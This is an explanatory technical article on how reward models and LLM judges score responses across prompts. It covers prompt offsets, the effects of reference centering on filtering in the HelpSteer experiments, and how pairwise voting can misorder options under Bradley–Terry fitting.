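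A reward model that ignored the prompt would have no prompt offsets, because the same text would get the same score everywhere. Its scores would have the same zero point for every prompt, but they would be useless for judging whether a response answers the question. Its mean score would still vary from prompt to prompt, since some questions draw longer answers, and an embedding of the prompt could partly predict those differences. So the predictability that Hasanaliyev and colleagues found could come from response features that can be scored without the prompt, from offsets, from real differences in quality, or from a mixture of these.

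### A judge that agrees about prompts more than about responses

Separating those causes requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the scorer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four responses. GPT-5 rated each response separately from 0 to 100, and each response also has a reference label between 0 and 1.

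Over all the responses, the judge's scores and the reference labels have a correlation of 0.47. After subtracting each prompt's mean from both, the correlation is 0.27. Differences between prompts account for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels. Covariance splits into a between-prompt and a within-prompt part, as variance does, so these figures show where the overall correlation comes from:

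$$r = \sqrt{B_S B_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{W_S W_O}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

$B$ and $W$ are the between-prompt and within-prompt shares of variance, for the judge's scores ($S$) and the reference labels ($O$). The within-prompt term contributes about 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06, to the overall correlation. The prompt means contribute the other 0.41, so they must correlate at about 0.53. A judge with the same prompt means would still reach an overall correlation of 0.41 if it ordered the responses to each prompt at random, and only about 0.63 if it got every response's deviation from its prompt mean exactly right.

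Landesberg's main interest is best-of-n selection, where only the deviations matter. To measure how much the judge helps, Landesberg uses the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random picking that a judge achieves, measured in average reference labels. Suppose four responses have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74 and the best pick is 0.90, so a perfect judge would gain about 0.16. A judge that gives all four the same score gains nothing on average, because its pick is random. Over the 5,000 prompts, the judge's recovery was 21.0 percent. It picked the best response 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing.

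Ties explain much of this. The judge could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5 percent of same-prompt pairs received equal scores. Landesberg found that the top score was shared in 99 percent of cases. The judge's scores also compress the differences between responses. When a response's reference label is 10 points above the prompt's average (on a 100-point scale), the judge's score is typically only 1.8 points above its own average.

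Landesberg ran a separate audit on 7,000 pairs to test whether the judge could distinguish tied responses. This time, the same model received both responses together and either chose one or returned a tie.

| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference labels, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

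The judge's separate ratings tied on 3,662 pairs whose reference labels differed. When the judge compared the responses in these pairs directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choice matched the labels 78.5 percent of the time. The judge could evidently distinguish many responses that it had rated the same.

The 21.1 percent in the audit is close to the 21.0 percent in the main test only by coincidence. The judge picks from four responses in the main test but from two in the audit, which is easier. The audit also includes 500 pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, and the judge was almost always right about those, which raises the recovery figures. Only the comparison between the two columns is fair. Landesberg reports that direct comparison does not always improve results in stricter tests with four responses.

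Landesberg also concludes that coarse scores don't fully explain the pattern, because forcing the ratings onto a 20-step scale left the results essentially unchanged. This is weak evidence, since the judge was already using only about 20 values. The audit found the same general pattern in five other judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a sample of 500 prompts.

The correlation of 0.53 between prompt means suggests that a judge rating responses one at a time can detect some of the difference in answer quality between prompts, even when it can't rank the answers to any one prompt. This inference depends on the reference labels, which Landesberg took from an earlier evaluation pipeline without recomputing them from votes or relabelling any responses. If the labels have prompt offsets of their own, they may correlate with the judge's scores because both are higher for the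 same kinds of question, regardless of answer quality, and the correlation alone can't rule this out.

The shares of 74 and 81 percent also depend heavily on which responses were tested. Three of the four responses to each prompt came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, two of them with the same instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. Such similar responses leave little variance within prompts. If Landesberg computed the shares directly from the means of four responses, correcting for chance would also lower them to roughly 65 and 75 percent. For human ratings of helpfulness, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate a between-prompt share of only 26 percent in HelpSteer and close to zero in HelpSteer2. Because the right share depends on the data, a scorer's share is informative only when compared with the share in trusted ratings of the same responses.

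### Learning a common scale from users' reactions

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to build a reward model whose scores mean the same thing on every prompt. They used WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and took the user's next message as evidence of how good the previous reply was. For example, a user who writes that the code doesn't run has judged the reply without being asked to and without seeing a second reply to compare it with.

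In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82 percent of users' next messages expressed no opinion of the reply, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. Peng and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort next messages into five classes: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral or ambiguous, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. They reclassified about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because a similar message nearby in the conversation was positive, and they corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. They then discarded the remaining neutral cases, leaving about 186,000 replies labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

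WildReward was trained on these labels with ordinal regression, a method for predicting ordered categories. For each reply, the model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities, which equals the expected label. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

Unlike a loss on score differences, this loss penalises offsets. If the model raised its probabilities for every reply to a cookery question, they would no longer match how often those replies satisfied users, and the loss would go up. The zero point is therefore as consistent across prompts as the labels are. The unit is more of a convention, because the final score counts each step between classes as 1 point, although ordinal regression doesn't assume that the steps are equal. Moving from rejection to error correction is therefore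 worth as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction.

To test WildReward, Peng and colleagues took conversations held out of training and labelled the replies as positive or negative. Two of them checked the negative cases by hand and removed any that seemed to reflect personal taste rather than a poor reply. On the remaining 948 replies, they measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen positive reply outscores a randomly chosen negative one. The replies answer many different prompts, so prompt offsets can change this figure. WildReward did significantly better than conventional reward models trained on preference pairs, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its training on a single global scale.

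The comparison favours WildReward in one respect, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same collection of conversations and much the same labelling procedure. Some of its lead over the other models, which lacked this training, may come from having learned how WildChat users react and how gpt-oss-120b labels their messages.

Users' reactions also depend on what they asked for. Someone who runs a piece of code finds out at once whether it works, while someone who asked for a story may just ask for another. If negative messages are more common after coding questions, a model could beat chance by giving low scores to every reply to a coding question, good or bad. The test would count this prompt offset as an improvement. A useful control would be a model that predicts the label when given only the user's question. Only WildReward's margin over that control would show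 that its scores reflect the replies. Peng and colleagues compare WildReward with other reward models, which doesn't rule out a prompt offset.

Some labels reflect one language model's opinion of another's reply, not only the user's. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b generally call for strong evidence in the user's message. When the message is unclear, the model may also look at the reply itself and mark it as positive if it is objectively good or as a rejection if it is poor. Peng and colleagues checked 100 examples from the finished dataset and found little noise. This is some reassurance about the labels as a whole, but it can't show that a given label stands for the same quality in coding and in fiction.

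Still, the test gives some evidence that training on absolute labels improves predictions of user satisfaction across conversations. It doesn't establish that the scores can be used to compare the quality of replies to different prompts. On HelpSteer's human ratings, WildReward selected responses about as well as ordinary reward models.

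## Selecting responses across many prompts

A developer who filters a dataset with a reward model needs to know whether the differences between the model's mean scores for different prompts help or hurt. A direct test can settle this, though variance shares and correlations can't. The developer filters a pool of responses by raw score, filters the same pool again after removing the prompt-level part of each score, and checks which set of kept responses is better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran this test in *Poolwise*, a recent preprint that also supplied several of the measurements above.

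### Filtering with and without prompt means

The Poolwise protocol needs a pool of responses to many prompts, with a reward-model score and an independent quality label for each response. It keeps the 30 percent of the pool with the highest scores, regardless of prompt, and averages the labels of the kept responses. It reports within-prompt ranking accuracy separately.

The main pool comes from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in which one 43-billion-parameter language model wrote four responses to each prompt and human raters graded each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the 378 validation prompts that have all four ratings, and each selection method picks 454 of the resulting 1,512 responses. A random selection averages 2.83 for helpfulness. Sorting by the human ratings gives 3.73, the highest average possible. The six core reward models,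 all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, select sets that average 3.20 to 3.33.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reference centering to remove the prompt-level part of the scores. Two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each wrote six new responses to every prompt. Each reward model scored these twelve references, and the researchers subtracted the mean of those scores from the scores of the prompt's four candidates, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. Centering made the pooled selection worse for all six reward models, although it should have improved the selection if the prompt means were only arbitrary offsets.

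| Reward model | Trained on | HelpSteer, raw scores | HelpSteer, change after centering | RoSE, change | IFEval, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | +0.003 | −0.059 |
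| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | −0.024 | −0.101 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | −0.009 | −0.107 |

The HelpSteer columns use the 0 to 4 helpfulness scale, and the other two pools use quality labels between 0 and 1. All six HelpSteer intervals exclude zero, though with only 378 prompts they are wide (−0.43 to −0.23 for Skywork-Reward-V2, −0.13 to −0.02 for DPA). Skywork-Reward-V2 loses the most from centering, with its advantage over random selection falling from 0.45 points to 0.11.

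A short formula shows where the loss comes from. If $A$ is the set kept by raw score, $B$ the set kept by centered score, and $K$ the number of responses in each, then

$$U(B) - U(A) = \frac{|B \setminus A|}{K}\,\big(\bar u_{\text{promoted}} - \bar u_{\text{displaced}}\big).$$

$U$ is the average label of a kept set. The fraction is the share of the kept set that centering replaces, and the bracket is the average label of the responses that enter minus that of the responses that leave. For Skywork-Reward-V2, centering replaced 50 percent of the set. The displaced responses had an average rating of 3.31 and the promoted ones 2.65, so $U$ changed by 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. The promoted responses were worse than a random draw from the pool, as they were for three of the other five models. After centering, a mediocre response can enter the set because the references for its prompt scored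 even lower, and a good response can drop out because the references for its prompt were good too. Depending on the model, the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates lost 29 to 102 of the 454 places, and the third with the worst-rated candidates gained 28 to 91.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also split the gap between each selection and the 3.73 maximum. For Skywork-Reward-V2's raw scores, the gap is 0.46 points. Changing how many responses are kept from each prompt, without changing the model's order within prompts, could recover 0.43 of it. Better ordering within prompts accounts for the other 0.04. No scorer could recover all of the 0.43, because the ideal allocation benefits from chance variation in individual human ratings. Even so, a team trying to improve this filter should probably work on comparisons between prompts first.

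Centering lowers quality at every keep rate from 10 to 70 percent. The researchers also used half the prompts to choose what fraction of the reference mean to subtract. The best fraction was zero for every model, except in one of Tulu-3's two halves, where it was 0.1. The size of the loss depends on which model writes the references. With six references from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, DPA's loss shrinks to 0.02 points, and its interval includes zero.

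The researchers also fitted predictors of helpfulness on half the prompts and tested them on the other half. A predictor that used only prompt-level information, which can't distinguish between responses to the same prompt, selected sets with an average helpfulness of 3.02 to 3.15, well above the 2.83 from random selection. For the two Skywork models, it did better than a predictor that used only the centered score. Combining the reference mean and the centered score with freely fitted weights gave no clear improvement over raw scores (−0.01 to +0.02).

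### Other pools and other scorers

RoSE is a set of news articles with summaries by different systems. Its quality label measures how many key facts from a reference summary appear in a system's summary. On 500 articles with eight summaries each, centering lowered the average label for five of the six models, and the interval excludes zero for four of those five. For the sixth, ArmoRM, the change was +0.003, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015.

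IFEval consists of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six responses to each of 541 prompts. With centering, the share of kept responses that followed every instruction was 6 to 11 percentage points lower. The choice of prompt matters a lot here because all six responses passed on 218 prompts, giving 1,308 passing responses when only 974 were to be kept. A scorer could therefore get a perfect result by picking responses from these prompts, without ranking the responses to any one of them.

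This is a problem for anyone using the kept set as training data. The prompts on which every response passes are presumably the easy ones, so favouring them improves the pass rate but may leave out the harder instructions a model most needs to learn. Selecting across prompts requires deciding whether an easy task done well counts as better than a hard task done fairly well, as does asking annotators to compare answers across prompts. RoSE and IFEval also differ from HelpSteer in subject, response source and quality label, so we can't tell from them which difference affects how much centering hurts selection.

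Two commercial LLM judges gave similar results on HelpSteer. The responses selected by Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 3.23, and that average fell by 0.10 points after centering. Those selected by Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 3.26, and that average fell by 0.22. For WildReward, the model trained on users' reactions, the average fell by 0.17.

### Training a model on prompt means

Training on ratings gives a reward model a reason to get prompt means right. Suppose a prompt has $n$ responses with scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$. Let $e_j = r_j - h_j$ be the errors and $\bar e = \bar r - \bar h$ their mean. The usual loss is the average squared error. Writing each error as $\bar e$ plus a deviation from it gives

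$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2}_{L_W} \;+\; \underbrace{(\bar r - \bar h)^2}_{L_B},$$

because the deviations sum to zero and the cross term vanishes. A prompt offset shifts every error and the mean error equally, so $L_W$, like the Bradley–Terry loss, leaves it free. Only $L_B$ ties the prompt's mean score to its mean rating. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 3 and 1, $L_W$ is 0 and $L_B$ is 1.

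In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) concluded from this difference between losses that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another if the model was trained by regression on ratings, but not necessarily if it was trained on preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. This is a strong conclusion, because the regression loss penalises wrong offsets only on the training prompts.

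Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect of $L_B$ by fine-tuning small Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways. The correct-mean models used the full loss, and the omitted-mean models used only $L_W$. The permuted-mean models used the full loss with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, so training pulled each prompt's scores towards another prompt's mean rating. All three versions had the same starting weights, data order and settings, and the researchers repeated each with five random seeds. The table gives results on 1,123 held-out prompts, where random selection averages 2.85.

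| Model size | Prompt means in training | Helpfulness of kept set | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

The correct-mean models selected the best set at both sizes and with every seed, by about 0.10 to 0.12 points. The omitted-mean models had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who compared these models on an ordinary benchmark would have picked a worse filter. The permuted-mean results rule out the possibility that any mean target would work, as it might if it only had to keep the scores in a sensible range. Shuffled means contain no information about individual prompts, so a network trained on them minimizes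 its loss by pulling every prompt's mean towards the overall average.

The omitted-mean models still beat random selection by 0.35 to 0.38 points. Some of this gain comes from choosing the better responses to each prompt. The rest probably comes from the kind of generalisation described earlier, which raises all of a prompt's scores when all its responses are good.

The results of a second experiment, with 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, are harder to interpret. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct-mean models again selected the best set from the 378-prompt HelpSteer pool, averaging 3.22, compared with 3.16 for omitted means and 3.14 for permuted means. But they also had the highest within-prompt accuracy, which may explain part of their lead. A comparison with models trained on the same pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss is more informative. Those models' kept set averaged only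 3.04, although they ranked responses within prompts slightly more accurately than either the omitted-mean or the permuted-mean models. Their lower average must therefore come mainly from poor comparisons between responses to different prompts, as one would expect from a loss that leaves the offsets free.

Mean ratings from HelpSteer2 help even though its human ratings have a between-prompt share of about zero, which means that knowing one response's rating doesn't help predict the rating of the other response to the same prompt. By chance, some pairs still consist of two good responses and others of two bad ones. The mean rating distinguishes these pairs, whereas a preference label only records which response was better.

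This also suggests that a model trained with $L_B$ learns about responses as well as prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct-mean models trained on HelpSteer kept their lead over both other versions even after reference centering. Centering cancels anything that raises the scores of candidates and references equally, so a better prompt offset can't account for the remaining lead. The models had presumably become better at detecting when a prompt's four candidates were all good or all poor.

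### Why scores cluster by prompt more than ratings do

Scores vary between prompts more than human ratings of the same responses do. On HelpSteer, the between-prompt share is 0.45 to 0.65 for the eighteen released scorers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, and 0.26 for the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, it is 0.34 to 0.64 for the six core models and −0.01 for the human ratings (the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance).

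Rating noise exaggerates the gap on HelpSteer. Each response has a single rating, and errors in those ratings add variance within prompts, which lowers the human share. Correcting for this gives a human share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of a single rater. Rating noise can't explain the gap on HelpSteer2, because the human share there is zero and the correction only multiplies it.

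A high share does not necessarily mean that the scorer is responding to the prompt. The researchers rescored every response under one fixed instruction instead of its real prompt. For Skywork-Reward-V2 on HelpSteer, the share was 0.56 with the real prompts and 0.61 with the fixed instruction. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic, format and length, so their scores cluster even when the scorer is given a different prompt. But the fixed instruction reduced the correlation across HelpSteer prompts between the core models' mean scores and the mean human ratings, from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of a prompt's mean score that tracks quality therefore depends on scoring the responses together with their real prompt.

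The higher correlations are slightly inflated because both means come from the same four responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the model's mean from half of each prompt's responses and the human mean from the other half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human means from the two halves correlate at only 0.38, so by this measure a reward model is not much worse than human raters at identifying the prompts that got good responses.

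The between-prompt share is still not a good way to choose a scorer. Among nine scorers on HelpSteer, the one with the lowest share and the one with the highest accuracy on the original RewardBench each selected a set 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best.

### What the two sets of human ratings measure

Prompt-level differences disappear in HelpSteer2's ratings, which affects any judgment of the reward models. Either the responses are about equally good across its prompts, or the rating procedure hides the differences. The dataset papers describe several changes that could explain the disappearance.

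| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | Four, all from one model | Two, always from different sources |
| Raters per response | One | At least three |
| Procedure | Each response rated independently | Both responses rated one after the other |
| Typical prompts | Business tasks, often with a long reference text | Conversations that ChatGPT users shared |
| Human between-prompt share | 0.26 | About 0 |

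Wang and colleagues had annotators rate HelpSteer2's two responses to each prompt in sequence so that a much better response would get a much higher rating. An annotator who grades by contrast pushes the two ratings apart, which can make the prompts' mean ratings more alike than the quality of the responses justifies. The two ratings have a slightly negative correlation (−0.08), which fits this account. But the correlation could also arise because the two responses always come from different sources, so when one comes from a strong model, the other is more likely to come from a weaker one.

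The annotators' ratings of other qualities are also inconclusive. The same people rated complexity by the same procedure, and those ratings have a between-prompt share of 0.63 on HelpSteer2, close to the 0.68 on HelpSteer. Rating in sequence evidently doesn't erase every difference between prompts. But the share for verbosity falls from 0.46 on HelpSteer to about zero on HelpSteer2.

More varied responses can't be the whole explanation either. Differences between prompts account for about 0.22 squared points of variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, and HelpSteer2's ratings have a total variance of about 1.6. If HelpSteer2's prompts differed as much as HelpSteer's, they would account for a share of about 0.14, well above the estimate of 0.02 from its large training set. The new prompts, the new procedure or both must therefore have reduced the differences between prompts. Modrzejewski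 and Radzikowski conclude that they can't separate the effects of response source, raters and procedure. To separate them, raters would have to grade the same responses under both procedures.

HelpSteer's ratings may err in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues told its raters to expect a variable number of outputs for each prompt, so one person may have rated several responses to the same prompt. A lenient rater would then raise the ratings for the whole prompt. But a rater's leniency isn't visible in the text, so it can't explain why reward models' mean scores predict human ratings on prompts outside their training data.

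### Useful scores without calibration

The centering results show that raw scores carry useful information about quality across prompts. Calibration across prompts requires more, because a score of 3 would have to predict the same quality whatever the prompt. Selecting by raw scores can work better than selecting by centered scores even when the raw scores are far from calibrated. For example, if each prompt's mean score is the true average quality of its responses plus an arbitrary offset, the offsets distort selection by raw scores, while selection by centered scores ignores the true differences between prompts. Raw scores then do better as long as those differences are larger than the offsets.

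Centering should therefore do less harm on HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly vary by prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered each score on a single other response to the same prompt, the sets kept by the core models lost 0.01 to 0.24 points on HelpSteer2 and 0.19 to 0.30 on HelpSteer. The two Skywork models lost almost nothing on HelpSteer2, but centering didn't improve the selection for any of the six models.

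The researchers also looked for offsets by scoring one polite reply with no real content under every HelpSteer2 prompt. For Tulu-3, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the mean scores of each prompt's real responses. Some of the variation in Tulu-3's prompt means therefore seems to come from the prompts, even though human raters saw hardly any difference between prompts in this dataset. The correlation was about zero for ArmoRM and −0.30 for DPA.

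Calibration matters most for fixed thresholds. As the first section reported, a cut-off that kept 30 percent of one half of HelpSteer kept far more of HelpSteer2 for five of the six core models. The exception, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, kept about 32 percent. For the other five, the average rating of the kept responses hardly changed, at 3.17 to 3.38 on the data used to set the cut-off and 3.19 to 3.37 on HelpSteer2. But the share of kept responses rated below 2 rose from 0.4–2.6 percent to 3.4–8.5 percent.

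Differences between the datasets explain some of this. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings have nearly the same mean as HelpSteer's, 2.87 against 2.79, but a larger standard deviation, 1.27 against 0.98, so HelpSteer2 has more responses at both extremes. The cut-off carried over acceptably for a developer who only needs a good average, but not for one who had planned for a fixed amount of data or had promised to keep bad responses under 3 percent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that the share of low-rated responses stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models, but that is a wide margin when the original value is around 1 percent.

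Nobody has yet shown that the better-rated selections produce a better language model. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered preference data by raw scores and by centered scores, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each filtered set. The two sets shared only 30 percent of their combined contents. Both trained models won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model, and the judges preferred neither over the other. The experiment could hardly have detected a difference between the filters, since neither measurably improved the starting model. In one version of the experiment, swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' verdicts on more than 70 percent of prompts.

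## How the set of options affects learned scores

The option set can affect scores both during training and when a response is scored. A pointwise reward model scores each response without the other candidates as input, but it learns from comparisons, so its scores depend on which responses annotators compared. With joint scorers, including many LLM judges, the score can also depend on the other candidates because they are part of the input.

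### Three responses that no set of scores fits

As explained earlier, rater noise that differs between prompts changes the unit of the scores. Noise can also differ between pairs of responses to the same prompt, which can even put the scores in the wrong order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. In every pair, most annotators pick the better response, but the majorities differ in size. The log-odds of picking the better response, which the Bradley–Terry model equates with score differences, are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive.

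Hurried annotators might vote this way if B and C were versions of the same draft, C contained an obvious mistake, and A took a different approach that was slow to check. Xing's model multiplies the difference in quality between two responses by the attention annotators give that pair. A narrow majority can therefore mean either that the responses are close in quality or that the difference is hard to see.

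No three scores can reproduce these votes. If A is $\varepsilon$ above B and B is $5\varepsilon$ above C, then A must be $6\varepsilon$ above C, but in the votes it is only $\varepsilon$ above. In general, scores can fit a set of log-odds exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Here, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$.

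Training finds the best compromise. When the log-odds are small and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss amounts to minimising squared error. With C's score set to 0, the scores $a$ and $b$ minimise

$$(a - b - \varepsilon)^2 + (a - \varepsilon)^2 + (b - 5\varepsilon)^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $2a - b = 2\varepsilon$ and $2b - a = 4\varepsilon$, so $a = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $b = 10\varepsilon/3$.

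| Pair | Log-odds in the votes | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | $\varepsilon$ | $-2\varepsilon/3$ |
| A over C | $\varepsilon$ | $8\varepsilon/3$ |
| B over C | $5\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon/3$ |

B now outranks A, although A is better and wins their direct comparison. The fit spreads the inconsistency of $5\varepsilon$ evenly over the three pairs, so each pair's score difference shifts by $5\varepsilon/3$. This shift reverses the order of A and B because it is larger than A's lead.

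The same thing happens with majorities of ordinary size. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 88 percent prefer B to C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by average win rate, which is 60 percent for A and 64 percent for B. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the model predicts that 53 percent of annotators will prefer B to A. A pointwise model trained on these votes would also score B above A, even though it doesn't take C as input when it scores either one. Without C in the training data, A would have the higher score.

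How the votes are distributed across pairs matters too. For small $\varepsilon$, A regains the lead if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't help. Xing also proves that if each pair may have its own level of attention and its own default bias (towards the more familiar format, say), the votes are consistent with any quality values. Xing suggests recording how long annotators take, because a slow, evenly split decision and a quick, lopsided one indicate different things about the pair. In the supporting perceptual experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Response times gave some information about the size of the difference, but single choices gave almost none. The participants also differed sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the same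 difference.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in real votes comparing language models on Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part, which no set of scores could account for, made up 4.2 percent of the vote-weighted sum of squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce a share of about 2.5 percent and would reach 4.2 percent less than one time in a hundred. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

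This is good evidence that no single set of scores fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. By comparison, the cyclic share in the three-response example is 31 percent. The Arena votes also pool many prompts and many people, so the cycles may come from differences in prompts or taste rather than from attention. Because the items are whole language models, the test provides little evidence about how often a reward model misorders two responses to the same prompt. Measuring that would take many votes on each pair of responses, which preference datasets rarely have.

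### A third option in a divided population

Honest disagreement can produce almost the same votes as inattention. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) imagine five people who each rank three colours. Three prefer blue to red and red to green, and the other two prefer red to green and green to blue. Blue therefore beats both red and green by 3 to 2, and red beats green by 5 to 0. These majorities are 60, 60 and 100 percent, compared with 60, 60 and 88 percent in the previous example.

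Removing one option can reverse the order in which a reward model ranks the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that standard reward-model training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. In an example with five voters, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, which correspond to average win rates of 70, 60 and 20 percent. Red ranks first, but if green is removed, blue beats red by 3 votes to 2.

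This violates the voting version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. In the example, adding green reversed the result between red and blue even though nobody changed their mind about those two.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether the reversal also occurs when models are actually trained. They simulated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one person from the population, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. The language model almost always answered blue when the data included only red and blue, but almost always answered red when green was added.

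Whether red is a mistake depends on what the scores are for. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it a mistake because a majority ranks blue first. But red can reasonably be defended as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people in five rank blue last. Xing's example allows no such defence, because A is better by assumption. A developer who sees only the vote shares can't tell which of the two situations produced them. Even in the colour example, it is hard to justify an answer that depends on whether someone happened to include green in the comparisons.

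One proposed alternative is to train the language model towards a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the options that no other set beats in majority comparisons. If one option beats every other by majority, it gets all the probability. A model trained this way answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

The protection is only partial, though. Suppose one person prefers red to blue to green, another green to red to blue, and a third blue to green to red. Each colour then beats one of the others by 2 to 1, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. Without green, red beats blue by 2 to 1 and gets all the probability. Green is not an irrelevant option here, since a majority prefers it to red. This kind of method also does not give each response a single score, which filtering and fixed thresholds need.

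### Near-duplicates and what pairs leave out

The other version of independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns the probabilities of choices. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The Bradley–Terry model extends to larger option sets in a way that guarantees this:

$$P(\text{choose } i \text{ from } S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

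The ratio for options $i$ and $j$ is $e^{r_i - r_j}$, and no other option appears in it.

People's choices often violate the condition when two options are nearly the same. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) retell a standard example from economics. Half of travellers prefer red buses to blue ones. Two companies run red buses, and travellers who like red are evenly split between them. Every pair of options is then split 50 to 50, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts that a third of travellers will take each. But half of travellers take the blue bus, and a quarter take each red one. Adding the second red bus therefore changes the ratio of travellers on the blue bus to those on the first red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

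Chatbot replies can also be near-duplicates. If users choose between one short answer and two long ones that differ by a few words, the long ones will mostly take votes from each other.

The choice version of the condition concerns what people choose from a menu, while the voting version concerns how a method combines their preferences. A population can satisfy one version and fail the other on the same pair of options. Of the five people choosing a colour, three pick blue and two pick red, and adding green to the menu changes nobody's pick. The ratio of blue to red stays at 3:2, as the choice version requires. But in the scores learned from their pairwise comparisons, blue is ahead of red before green is added and red is ahead afterwards, which violates the voting version.

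Cherapanamjeri and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry assumption with a model in which each person's utilities for the options are drawn from a joint Gaussian distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariances describe which likes go together, so someone who values one red bus highly will usually value the other highly too. The researchers prove that pairwise comparisons can't determine $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, however many people vote. For example, if all the means are zero, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the covariances are, so the votes carry no information about the covariances.

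Asking people to pick the best of three solves this problem. In the bus example, if the two red buses appeal to the same people, each gets 25 percent of a three-way vote and the other bus gets 50 percent. If tastes for the three buses are unrelated, each gets a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices determine all the means and covariances, except for a zero point and an overall unit, which no choice data could reveal. The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

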